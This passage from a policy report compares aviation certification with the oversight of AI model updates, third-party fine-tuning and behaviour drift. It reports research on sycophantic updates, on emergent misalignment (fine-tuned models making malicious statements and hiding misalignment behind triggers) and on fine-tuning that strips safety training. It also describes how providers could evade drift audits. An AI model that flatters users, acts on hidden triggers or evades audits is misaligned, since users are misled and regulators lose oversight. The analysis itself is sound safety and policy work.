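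The FAA's first directive did not prevent the second crash. Nine days after the Lion Air accident, the agency ordered operators to add a procedure for uncommanded stabiliser movement to the flight manual. The directive did not mention MCAS, and the aircraft kept flying until regulators around the world grounded it after the Ethiopian crash. The FAA could reach every US operator quickly, but the remedy it ordered was inadequate.

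Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The act requires manufacturers to adopt safety management systems and to analyse the safety of design changes comprehensively, according to Business Traveler USA's *Congress Passes FAA Management Reform*. The FAA must also directly approve the manufacturer's employees who do certification work on the agency's behalf, and their supervisors face civil penalties for pressuring them.

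Another provision, which CustomsMobile reproduces, required the FAA to make applicants for an amended certificate list all new systems and intended changes in a single document at the start. Such a list would have made MCAS harder to overlook, but it covers only what the applicant knows at the time, so a list from 2012 could not have included the 2016 expansion. The Act lets applicants make further changes during development and leaves their other disclosure duties in place. In August 2026 the changed product rule still referred to "the change and areas affected by the change", and the Department of Transportation's inspector general lists its 2021 recommendation to update the rule as open.

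### Replacing a software version on the Airbus A320

On 30 October 2025, the nose of an Airbus A320 flying as JetBlue flight 1230 dropped without a command from the pilots. The autopilot stayed on, and the aircraft lost a little height. Airbus traced the problem to the elevator aileron computer, which helps control the flight. Airbus' *Alert Operators Transmission* (2025) reported that the computer was vulnerable to solar flares when it ran software version L104. According to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), a software update had introduced the weakness. In the worst case, the computer could move the elevators sharply enough to overstress the aircraft.

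EASA issued an emergency directive on 28 November, and the FAA followed the same day. Airlines had to replace or modify the affected computers before the next flight, usually by going back to version L103+. About 6,000 aircraft worldwide were affected, according to ch-aviation's *Airbus recalls around 6,000 A320s*. The software fix essentially reversed a recent update and took a few hours at most, according to ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue*, though some older aircraft needed new hardware.

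FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) covered 2,007 US aircraft, of which about 550 had a configuration that might need the work. The FAA estimated three hours of labour per aircraft, or $255, and $140,250 for all 550, excluding parts. An airline could fly an unmodified aircraft to a repair site in no more than three flights, without passengers.

EASA's *Airworthiness Directive AD No.: 2026-0134* (2026), which replaced the emergency order in July, identifies the affected computers by two part numbers. It bans airlines from reinstalling them on corrected aircraft and from changing any other aircraft into the affected configuration. It allows later computers as replacements if they are not among those affected.

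The order worked quickly partly because the cause was known and an acceptable older version was available. Airbus needed four weeks after the JetBlue flight to establish both. The regulators could then name the faulty version, and each airline could look up which of its aircraft had it.

### A supplemental certificate for a fine-tuned model

If AI regulation copied aviation, a software company that fine-tuned another developer's model to draft contracts would need a supplemental certificate. The company would rely on the original model's approval and show that its own change, and the areas affected by it, were safe.

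Engineers can show where the loads from a new cargo door become negligible, but a company fine-tuning another developer's model could not identify the affected areas in advance, and neither could a developer updating its own model. Fine-tuning on contracts, for example, can weaken a model's refusals on unrelated subjects. The company would therefore have to repeat most of the developer's tests, and an aircraft manufacturer needs a new type certificate when a change requires an almost complete investigation. A supplemental certificate would save little work unless someone found a reliable way to limit the tests.

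The company's access to design data would depend on how the developer released the model. With an open-weight model, the company has every weight, which is more design data than an aircraft modifier gets by buying an airliner. But it cannot tell from the weights alone which dangerous abilities the developer tested for, how the developer tested them, or what training it used to suppress them. With a hosted model, the company may never see the weights, but the developer has them and its own tests, so it could test each fine-tuned version before making it available. The developer could refuse to serve a version that failed, which it cannot do once the weights are public.

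A separate certificate would suit a scaffold better, since its code is distinct from the model. However, a reviewer who examined only the scaffold and whatever it had altered would overlook the model, just as reviewers applying the changed product rule to the 737 MAX overlooked its angle-of-attack sensors. A chatbot that sometimes confuses two file names does little harm in conversation, but if a new scaffold lets the same model delete files, the same error can destroy a customer's work.

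### A directive for a faulty model

For a hosted model, a compulsory fix could be easier to carry out than the A320 order, because only the provider would have to act. If an update had caused the fault, the provider could restore the previous version, as long as it had kept a copy and that version had no comparable fault.

Reverting to an earlier version would not help if the dangerous ability had been present since the first release. The provider would have to retrain the model, add a filter or withdraw it. Retraining produces another changed model, so the regulator would need evidence that the fix worked and had not caused a new problem. The regulator's position would be closer to the FAA's after the Lion Air crash, when the agency could issue an order within days but the right remedy was much less clear.

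Aviation's tools depend on registered aircraft, known operators and access to the original design data. Hosted models meet these conditions much better than open-weight models do:

| Condition | Aircraft | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered units | Each aircraft has a serial number and a registration | No public register, but the provider can record every version it runs | No register of copies |
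| Known operators | The regulator knows the owners and airlines | The provider operates the model and knows its direct customers, though often not their users | Some companies offer the model publicly; private users are mostly unknown |
| Original design data | The manufacturer has it; a modifier may have to buy or reconstruct it | The provider has the weights and its own training and test records | Anyone can get the weights, but usually not the full training data or test records |

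The regulator could require a hosted provider to keep old versions and a dated log of which one was running. It could not do this for copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. A law could make every user responsible for installing a fix, as the FAA does with aircraft operators, but the regulator would not know whom to notify or inspect. An altered aircraft still has its serial number, so its owner can tell whether a directive applies. Someone who fine-tunes an open-weight model can give the new file any name, and a later user may not know which model it came from. A government could order companies to stop hosting the faulty version, but private copies would keep running.

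## Developer updates and how to tell whether a model is still the same

An airline can look up a part number to find out whether an aircraft has a faulty flight computer. The user of a hosted AI model usually knows only the product's name, and the developer can change almost everything else about the product while keeping that name. A regulator that wants to approve some updates and exempt others first needs a way to tell that an update has happened.

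### What can change behind a product name

A hosted model has at least seven layers that can change while its name stays the same:

- the weights, which the developer alters by further training;
- the system prompt;
- the filters, separate programs that block certain requests or answers;
- the routing, which decides which model or server handles each request;
- the numerical precision, since a provider can store each weight with fewer digits (quantisation) to save memory and money;
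- the serving software and hardware, which carry out the calculations and pick each word of the answer;
- the tools and settings around the model, such as web search, memory and how long the model reasons before it answers.

A silent update is a change to any of these layers that the provider does not tell users about. Behaviour drift is a change over time in how a service with the same name responds to the same inputs. Drift can also follow an announced update, and the provider may not know beforehand how the update will alter the answers. It does not always come from the developer's management, either. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) lists three incidents in 2025 in which xAI's chatbot Grok ran on a system prompt that a rogue employee or a bad update had altered.

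### The pace of releases

Developers also replace whole models quickly. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* dates the release of Claude Opus 4.6 to February 2026 and Opus 4.7 to 16 April. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) collects further dates from developers' changelogs and release notes. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August and Gemini 3.8 Flash on 2 September. On 8 October, Google began redirecting requests for 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash, so customers who requested the older model by name got it for only eight weeks.

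Of the four models that Facchini's study first tested in September 2025, Google and Mistral had retired theirs by June 2026, and a hosting company had withdrawn DeepSeek's from its standard service. The providers' documents promised between zero and six months' notice of such changes. In both cases where Facchini could check, the provider did not give the notice it had promised. These findings cover only the models that Facchini happened to audit.

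### Two updates to GPT-4 models

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) is the best-known early study of drift, though it is now mainly of historical interest. It compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and its predecessor, GPT-3.5, on the same questions. One task was to reason step by step about whether a number was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to four, because the June version gave only a verdict, without the reasoning requested. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The June version of GPT-4 also answered fewer sensitive questions, and more of its code failed to run as delivered.

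Many readers took this as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) objected in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that readers were mistaking a change in behaviour for a loss of capability. Developers regularly repeat fine-tuning but not pre-training, and fine-tuning mainly affects which existing capabilities a model displays. The first version of the study had tested only prime numbers. When Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers, the March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite", so neither was checking whether the numbers were prime. In the coding test, the June version put extra text around its programs, and the study had tested whether the unedited output ran, not whether the code was correct.

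The accuracy figures above come from a later version of the study, which added 500 composite numbers and still found a large drop. This is probably because Chen and colleagues sampled from all composites in the range, including many divisible by 2 or 5, which the March version could spot. Narayanan and Kapoor chose hard composites with no factor below 30. Their critique therefore holds for capability, but the June version still answered the same prompt worse. They accept that this is as disruptive as a loss of capability for a business whose software depended on the old answers. A regulator has more reason to distinguish between capability and behavior, since an update that stops a model from displaying a dangerous ability may leave the ability in place.

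OpenAI's update to GPT-4o in April 2025 is better documented, because the company explained what it had tested. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the update as the latest in a series. Since May 2024, OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in ChatGPT, all under the same name. For each one, staff tried many small post-training changes separately and then combined them into one model.

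The April version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. In an early assessment, OpenAI attributed this to a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial on its own. One change rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up, which weakened another reward that had been limiting sycophancy. The separate reviews of the 737 MAX's systems similarly missed how the systems interacted.

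Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests of skills and behaviour generally looked good. In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new version. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users, and no release test measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers.

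OpenAI rolled the update out on 24 and 25 April. By Sunday the 27th it had concluded the behaviour was unacceptable, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle, and it admitted that it had not described the changes fully enough in its release notes.

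A rule that allowed any update that passed the developer's existing tests would have allowed this one. A provider can also quickly reverse an update to a hosted model. OpenAI needed four days from full release to full rollback, mostly because it took two days to recognise the problem.

### Changes that leave the weights alone

In August and September 2025, users complained that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that Anthropic traced the complaints to three faults in its infrastructure. The first sent some requests to the wrong kind of server, affecting 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour, on 31 August. The second, a wrong setting on one group of servers, corrupted the choice of words. The third, a hidden bug in the compiler that translates the serving software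 into instructions for the chips, affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

The routing fault lasted from 5 August to 4 September, according to Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a notice on the company's status page. Anthropic took weeks to diagnose the faults, partly because it runs Claude on three kinds of hardware and each fault caused different symptoms at different rates. Its own evaluations missed the problem, in part because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, according to an Anthropic passage quoted in Willison's *Anthropic: A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025).

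Something similar happened in spring 2026 with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. On 4 March the company reduced the default amount of reasoning from high to medium, and told users so in the product. On 26 March it released a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions left idle for an hour. A bug cleared it on every later turn, so Claude kept forgetting why it had done things. On 16 April Anthropic added a line to the system prompt limiting the length of Claude's answers.

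Anthropic had tested that line internally for weeks and found no harm. After complaints, it ran a broader set of tests, and one showed a 3% drop in performance for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The company had reversed all three changes by 20 April. Programmers who used the same models through Anthropic's API, which lets other software send requests to a model, saw no change, because the faults were all in the product around the models. Anthropic has since promised to test every change to Claude Code's system prompt on each model, and to introduce riskier changes gradually.

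Outside researchers have also reported drift in model versions that were supposed to stay fixed. Facchini asked a version of GPT-4.1 dated 14 April 2025 to decide on investments in start-ups whose founders differed only in name and university. He made 5,400 requests in September 2025 and repeated them a year later with identical prompts. The model favoured founders from elite universities both times, but the effect was only about four-fifths as large the second time. Facchini's software did not record in 2025 which model the server reported using, so the comparison assumes that the code requested the right version. Facchini interprets the drift as the result of a change in how OpenAI served the model, but does not claim to have established the cause.

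Other 2026 findings vary in strength:

- *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) used a dated version of GPT-4o to grade AI agents that adapt to their grader. In May the grader had a strong effect on the agents' preferences, and in June it had exactly none in all eight runs. The paper infers a silent update, although a broken measurement could also produce eight exact zeros.
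- *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared two tests of ChatGPT-5 through the API. In August 2025 the model showed about ten times as many negative behaviours as positive ones in long conversations, and in October the ratio was roughly the reverse. Here the name carried no date, and Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, notes that the provider can point such a name at a newer version.
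- *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found that one component of a model's bias halved between June and August while another did not move at all. A single overall score could have hidden the change. The paper concludes that "pinned weights are not pinned behavior".

None of these researchers could see what the provider had changed, if anything.

### How an outsider can test for a change

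An outsider can check whether two versions of a model behave the same by collecting many answers from each and testing whether both sets could have come from the same distribution, meaning the same probability for every possible answer. Statisticians call this a two-sample test. Comparing single answers does not work, because most services pick words partly at random, so an unchanged model can answer the same question differently.

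Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed such a test for language models. They send the same prompts to both versions and score how similar any two answers to a prompt are, by counting the positions at which they have the same word or word fragment. They then calculate a distance between the two samples:

distance = average similarity within sample A + average similarity within sample B − 2 × average similarity between A and B.

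If the versions are the same, an answer from A resembles the answers from B as much as it resembles others from A, and the distance is close to zero. To judge whether a distance is too large to be chance, the tester can shuffle the answers between the two samples many times and recalculate the distance each time. If the real distance exceeds 95% of the shuffled ones, the tester concludes that the versions differ. When the versions are the same, the tester will wrongly reach this conclusion about 5% of the time.

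Gao and colleagues tried this on five open-weight models that they had altered by quantisation or by adding a hidden statistical watermark to the text. With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4%, meaning it detected the change in about three-quarters of trials. It was much worse at detecting a mild reduction in precision, from 32 to 16 bits per number. It also detected fine-tuning on code more than half the time, even though the test prompts asked for continuations of Wikipedia articles. This supports the point that an update aimed at one skill can change a model's answers on other tasks.

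They then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, at less than a dollar per audit. Eleven gave answers that did not match those from the weights Meta had published. One company's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different developer's model. This distance is only a rough guide to quality. It correlated moderately with differences in accuracy on a programming test, and two services could be equally bad in different ways.

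An outsider can't compare a closed model with published weights, but can compare its answers with ones saved earlier. Newer methods make this cheap enough to do every day. Chauvin and Lalanne's group look for prompts on which the two most likely first words are almost exactly tied. At the lowest randomness setting, a tiny change to the model breaks the tie, and one word stops appearing. The researchers checked 53 services daily for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. The host's public changelog confirmed one of these changes: the company had redirected requests for a small Mistral model to a different model twice the size. Hourly checks would have cost an average of $0.52 per service per year.

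Some services also report the probability the model gave each word. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues used these probabilities to detect a single step of fine-tuning at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods (*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, 2025).

These tests are much less effective against a provider that wants to hide a substitution. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained programs to tell a model's text from that of its quantised version, but the programs did no better than guessing. Gao's test had less than 20% power against quantisation of the smaller models. It did better on the larger ones, but was no better than chance if the provider used the quantised version for only 20% of requests. A provider could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

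A very sensitive test will also raise false alarms about honest providers. Cai and colleagues sent 100 queries to several services with randomness switched off, and none exactly matched the output of the same model on their own computers, probably because of differences in hardware and software. *API-TAIL* (2026) made some progress on reducing false alarms by looking for individual answers that the claimed model would be very unlikely to write. It kept false alarms to 6.9% or less on each of 26 honest services, and in 13 of 16 settings it had at least a 69% chance of detecting a provider that used a different model for one request in ten.

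A regulator with legal access to the provider's weights would not need such indirect evidence. It could run the approved weights itself with the same random seed, the number that fixes the model's otherwise random choices, and compare each answer with the provider's. *DiFR* (2025) distinguishes this kind of check from tests that compare only the overall distribution of answers.

### Telling whether a change matters

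The tests above need only a few hundred answers because they check for any difference in wording, and most updates change the wording of many answers. Measuring whether a rare failure has become more common takes far more data.

Suppose a chatbot gives a harmful answer to 1% of some type of request, and an update raises this to 2%. The tester accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants 80% power. If p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates, the usual formula for the number of prompts per version is

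n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)².

With p₁ = 0.01 and p₂ = 0.02, this gives 7.84 × 0.0295 ÷ 0.0001, or about 2,300 prompts per version. With only 250 per version, a tester would expect two or three failures from the old version and five from the new one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Telling a rate of 0.1% from 0.2% would take about 23,500 prompts per version. The prompts also have to be independent. Six paraphrases of one question provide less information than six separate questions, which Kaplan's analysis takes into account.

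A regulator would usually want evidence that an update has not made the model worse. Failing to find a difference is weak evidence of this, because a small test misses most differences. The developer should have to show that any increase in the failure rate is smaller than a stated limit. If both versions really fail 1% of the time, the developer needs about 4,900 prompts per version to have an 80% chance of ruling out an increase of half a percentage point, with a 5% risk of wrongly ruling one out. For a limit of a tenth of a point, it needs about 122,000 per version.

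Kaplan's method includes such limits. It also includes a null test, in which the tester compares two samples from the same unchanged model to measure how much they differ through noise alone. Kaplan then tested how well the method could detect drift of a known strength by fine-tuning two small models on medical advice and varying the proportion of it that was subtly harmful.

One of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, can reason before it answers. With reasoning switched on, its answers hardly changed until 90% of the training examples were harmful, but with reasoning switched off, the same weights gave steadily worse answers as the harmful share grew. A developer that tested only the default setting could therefore approve an update and see the drift only after shortening the reasoning. Developers do change this setting, as Anthropic did in March 2026 when it lowered Claude Code's default reasoning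 level to reduce long waits. Kaplan's result comes from one small model, so it is uncertain how far it applies to frontier models.

### Four definitions of "the same model"

If an approval covers a model and not its successors, someone has to define where one ends and the next begins. Laws under which a "substantial modification" triggers new duties face this problem too. There are at least four possible definitions, and they give different answers in the cases above:

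| Case | Identical weights | Shared lineage | Equivalent behaviour | Identical complete system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March to June 2023 | Probably different | Probably the same | Different | Different |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Different | Same | Different, though OpenAI's tests had not shown the problem | Different |
| Claude faults, August and September 2025 | Same | Same | Different for affected requests | Different |
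| Claude Code changes, spring 2026 | Same | Same | Different, though the first tests found no harm | Different |
| Redirected Mistral model, January 2026 | Different | Different | Different | Different |

The easiest definition to enforce is that two models are the same if their weights are identical. An inspector can compute a hash of the weights file, a short code that changes if any number in the file changes, and compare it with the approved model's hash. This check would have caught the GPT-4o update but neither of the Claude episodes. Under this definition, even a harmless adjustment to the weights would count as a new model.

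Under the lineage definition, all models that developers derive from one pre-trained model count as the same. This is too loose for approving updates, since it would have exempted all of OpenAI's changes to GPT-4o. But it has some use in deciding what to test. Facchini found a preference for founders from elite universities in every model tested, from five developers, so evidence that the bias existed carried over to successors, though evidence of its size did not.

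Equivalent behaviour within a tolerance is closest to what a regulator cares about, but the regulator has to choose both the tests and the tolerance. GPT-4o would have passed in April 2025 because nobody had included a test for sycophancy. A suitable tolerance can also be hard to find. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) asked chatbots to score political actions every day in the weeks before the November 2026 midterm elections. After 25 days, the scores of four chatbot configurations had moved by an average of 0.46 to 0.62 points. Their scores differed from those of other models on the same day by 0.67 to 0.88 points, so a tolerance wide enough to allow that much drift would come close to accepting a different model. The study acknowledges that the election may have made the drift larger than usual.

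The strictest definition requires the complete system to stay identical, including the prompt, filters, software and hardware. Under this definition, every case in the table counts as a change, but so does every corrected typo in a system prompt. A large service may not have a single system to approve. Anthropic runs the same model on three hardware platforms, and OpenAI tries new versions on a small share of users while everyone else has the old one.

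A regulator could use more than one of these definitions. It could require the provider to log every change to the complete system, require testing whenever the weights change, and use the change in behaviour to decide whether approval is necessary. This resembles the 50.59 process, in which the reactor licence holder screens many changes and fully evaluates only some. But screening depends on knowing which changes are harmless, and Anthropic's line about shorter answers looked harmless for weeks.

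### Dated snapshots and change logs

Some developers let API customers request a dated snapshot, a version that the developer promises not to replace. This gives auditors a fixed version to test and customers time to prepare for a new one. In 2023 OpenAI kept snapshots for only a few months, according to Narayanan and Kapoor, but the GPT-4.1 snapshot in Facchini's study was still available 19 months after its release.

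Snapshots have drawbacks. The provider has to reserve computing capacity for old models, and customers have to repeat their own tests whenever the provider retires one. An old snapshot also keeps its faults, so a regulator might want a provider to preserve a version as evidence but stop offering it. A snapshot normally fixes only the weights, so a customer who requested a dated version of Claude Sonnet 4 in August 2025 could still have had requests sent to the wrong servers.

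A public change log would cover the other layers, if the provider filled it in properly. Chauvin and Lalanne's group detected eight changes but could explain only one with certainty, because the host had published the redirection. Facchini proposes that providers identify the exact version in every response and announce changes in advance. Under this proposal, a change would also trigger a new audit, replacing fixed intervals such as the one year that New York City accepts for a bias audit of hiring software. These requirements would add considerable work for a company that edits its system prompt every few days. Some log entries would also help attackers, for example by revealing that the provider had just relaxed a filter, so a regulator might need a fuller log than the public gets.

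A log is only as reliable as the company that writes it. Cai and colleagues suggest checking it with trusted execution environments, secure areas of a chip that can certify which weights and software are running. In their trial with one small model, this reduced total output by less than 3% when 64 requests ran at once. Providers would have to adopt them and publish enough about their software for others to verify the certificates. Even then, a certificate would show only that the provider was running the software it had named. It would not have revealed the compiler bug that degraded Claude Haiku 3.5, because the fault was in software that Anthropic meant to use.

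## Modification of models by third parties

A developer can log its own updates, but it may never hear about changes that other companies make to its models. Cursor, which sells programming software, used a Kimi model to help build its coding agent Composer 2, according to Fortune (2026). Kimi comes from Moonshot AI, a Beijing company that publishes its models' weights. In cases like this, one firm has tested the original model and another sells the resulting product.

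### Four ways to change another developer's model

The original developer keeps most control when the outsider uses its fine-tuning service. The customer uploads training examples, and the provider trains a separate copy of the model on its own computers. The customer can then send requests to that copy. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) studied OpenAI's fine-tuning service for GPT-3.5 Turbo in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. Customers chose the data and the number of passes through it, and OpenAI controlled the rest of the training. Such a provider can inspect the data, add examples of safe behaviour, test the new version and refuse to run it. But inspection means reading data that the customer may want to keep confidential, and it does not help if harmless-looking data has harmful effects.

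If an outsider downloads a model's weights and fine-tunes them elsewhere, the developer cannot see the data or the result, and cannot stop the training. It can still set licence conditions, and Moonshot released the weights of its Kimi K3 model under a restrictive licence, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*. Qi and colleagues suggest that a licence could require modifiers to pass the developer's safety checks before they release a fine-tuned version, though they accept that this would be difficult to enforce. Such a condition might restrain a company with a reputation and assets to protect, but it would probably not restrain an anonymous user.

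Merging combines the weights of two or more models, usually ones fine-tuned from the same original. The simplest method averages their corresponding weights, which takes no training data and very little computing power. Third parties need the weights to do this, so in practice merging affects open-weight models, and the original developers learn of it only if somebody publishes the result. The source models may come from different modifiers, and good test results for each one do not establish that the merged model is safe.

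An outsider can also add a scaffold without changing the weights. If the provider hosts the model, it can read every input and output, including instructions to use a tool, and can filter requests or close the account. It usually cannot see the scaffold's code or what the tool did after the model's answer arrived. If the outsider runs downloaded weights, the developer cannot see the inputs and outputs either.

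Some companies use one model's answers as training data for another. Thinking Machines, an American AI company, used Kimi K2.5 to generate early post-training data for its own model, according to Fortune. The practice leaves Kimi K2.5 unchanged, so a rule about modified models would not cover it, even though the new model may pick up some of Kimi's behaviour.

### What ordinary fine-tuning does to safety training

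Qi and colleagues tested whether customers with no bad intentions could damage a model's safety training. They wrote 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 categories drawn from the uses that OpenAI and Meta prohibited. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5. After one pass of training on Alpaca, a widely used set of everyday instructions and answers, GPT-3.5 Turbo got a 5, the most harmful rating, on 31.8% of the instructions.

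The researchers then mixed examples of safe refusals into the same training data. The rate fell to 21.8% with 250 of them but was still 22.1% with 1,000, and the model remained less safe than before fine-tuning. Safety was consistently weaker for some categories of request, including malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning. Training with larger adjustments to the weights at each step, or with fewer examples per step, generally reduced safety further.

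Qi and colleagues offer two possible explanations. The model may partly forget its safety training when it learns something new, or training it to be more helpful may work against its tendency to refuse. GPT-3.5 Turbo is obsolete, so the exact rates are mainly of historical interest. People who want to remove a model's safeguards can often do so cheaply, and sometimes in ways that routine tests miss.

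### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can make it misbehave on unrelated ones, and Nature published the result in January 2026. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a summary of the paper. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also answered about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to programming with malicious statements, such as that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers. Betley's group called this emergent misalignment and found it in other models, including Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

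*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect did not appear in control models trained on secure code or on insecure code that the data presented as educational. Flawed code was therefore not enough by itself, and it seems to have mattered that the model was learning to give flawed code to someone who had not asked for it.

The 20% figure depends heavily on the choice of questions. Schreiber and Goldstein point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) that it comes from eight questions that Betley's group selected afterwards because the answers were interesting. On the 48 questions the group had fixed in advance, the rate was 6%.

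Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and then looked for it in 12 open-weight models with between 4 billion and 671 billion weights. They trained one copy of each model on 5,400 examples of insecure code and another copy on secure code, then repeated the comparison with a different random seed. They asked the models to complete 240 neutral sentences, including one that began by saying someone had betrayed the speaker's trust. The copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote that the speaker ended the friendship, while the copy trained on insecure code wrote that the speaker threatened the person with a gun and shot them.

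Only two of the 12 models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became significantly more misaligned in both runs. Three others did so in only one run. The first two both have more than 200 billion weights, which suggests that larger models are more susceptible, although two models are weak evidence. Models that started out better aligned also tended to deteriorate more.

More encouragingly, the study found that the models learned most of the coding task before they became misaligned. In five of the seven runs that produced misalignment, Schreiber and Goldstein could have stopped training when the model had learned at least 90% of the task and showed no significant misalignment. In the other two, they would have had to stop at 75% and 87%. They could not stop GPT-4o's training partway, because OpenAI does not give customers the intermediate versions. But when they greatly reduced the size of the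 training adjustments, about three-quarters of the misalignment disappeared and the model kept almost all of its new skill. They conclude that emergent misalignment is "an avoidable training artifact". However, a modifier can only avoid it this way by testing for misalignment on unrelated subjects, and a company that wants a better coding assistant may not think to do that.

Mixing other data into fine-tuning may also reduce broad misalignment. *Activation Oracles* (2025) fine-tuned two small models on each of three datasets, which contained bad medical advice, risky financial advice and the promotion of extreme sports. Earlier work had found that these datasets cause broad misalignment. When ordinary chat made up half of the training data, five of the six resulting models showed almost no misalignment, and the sixth gave misaligned answers 18% of the time.

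### Why it might happen

One explanation is that models learn to imitate many kinds of character during pre-training, and that narrow training on bad answers strengthens the unpleasant ones. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers at OpenAI compared a model's internal activity before and after such training and found a pattern they called a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the model more misaligned and suppressing it made the model less so. Fine-tuning on a small amount of harmless data, even on an unrelated subject, could reverse the misalignment. The pattern was sometimes detectable before the model's answers showed a problem, so a provider might be able to use it as an early warning.

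Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar patterns in four open-weight models. Strengthening a single pattern made previously well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. When they searched a million web documents for text that activated the patterns, they repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. This is fairly good evidence that the patterns behind the bad behaviour are already in the model before anyone fine-tunes it.

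Another explanation is that models respond to the intentions the training data implies, which fits the result for educational code. Schreiber and Goldstein stress how long the training continues. These explanations could all be partly right. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) note in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that supporters of each explanation have used different data, models and training methods, so nobody can yet test the explanations against each other.

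Domingues and colleagues ran the same tests on eight open-weight models trained on 13 datasets. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy, and left out questions on the subject the models had been trained on. Twelve of the datasets had a harmless counterpart with the same prompts but good answers, and models trained on the counterparts showed almost no effect. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment often misbehaved in different ways. A regulator that limited only the overall rate could therefore approve a modified model that had become much more deceptive, as long as it had improved in other respects.

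Two further findings show why it is harder to police modifications by inspecting data or testing the result. Domingues and colleagues report that researchers have produced emergent misalignment with examples that look innocent individually, such as statements of aesthetic preference. Some remedies also partly hide the problem. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes an experiment in which three remedies that developers use in practice reduced misalignment, but what remained appeared only in response to particular triggers, some of them completely harmless prompts.

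It may become possible to predict which behaviour a modification will affect. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded models' internal activity on the test questions before fine-tuning, and used it to partly predict how well aligned the answers would be afterwards. If such predictions became reliable, a modifier could focus its tests on the most likely problems, and an AI version of the supplemental type certificate would save much more work.

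### How little computing power a modifier needs

The computing power for training is roughly proportional to the number of weights multiplied by the number of tokens, the words and word fragments that the model processes. If a modifier adjusts all the weights of an existing model, the comparison with the original training therefore comes down to tokens. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models on 550 billion tokens and later tried to change what they knew by fine-tuning them on 305 million. The ratio is

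305 million ÷ 550 billion ≈ 0.00055,

or about one part in 1,800. The fine-tuning took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, and O'Brien's group considers this an unusually heavy test.

Most fine-tuning needs far less computing power than the original training. If each of Betley's 6,000 examples were 500 tokens long, the set would contain 3 million tokens. For a model originally trained on ten trillion tokens, fine-tuning on this set would take less than a millionth of the original computing power. A threshold based on computing power, like the one in the EU's guidance for companies that modify models, would miss such a change.

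### Leaving dangerous material out of training

Developers usually add safety training as a last step, and fine-tuning can undo it because the underlying knowledge is still in the model. O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, tried to keep the knowledge out of the model from the start. They chose biology relevant to biological weapons but fairly harmless in itself, so they could study the problem without training a dangerous model.

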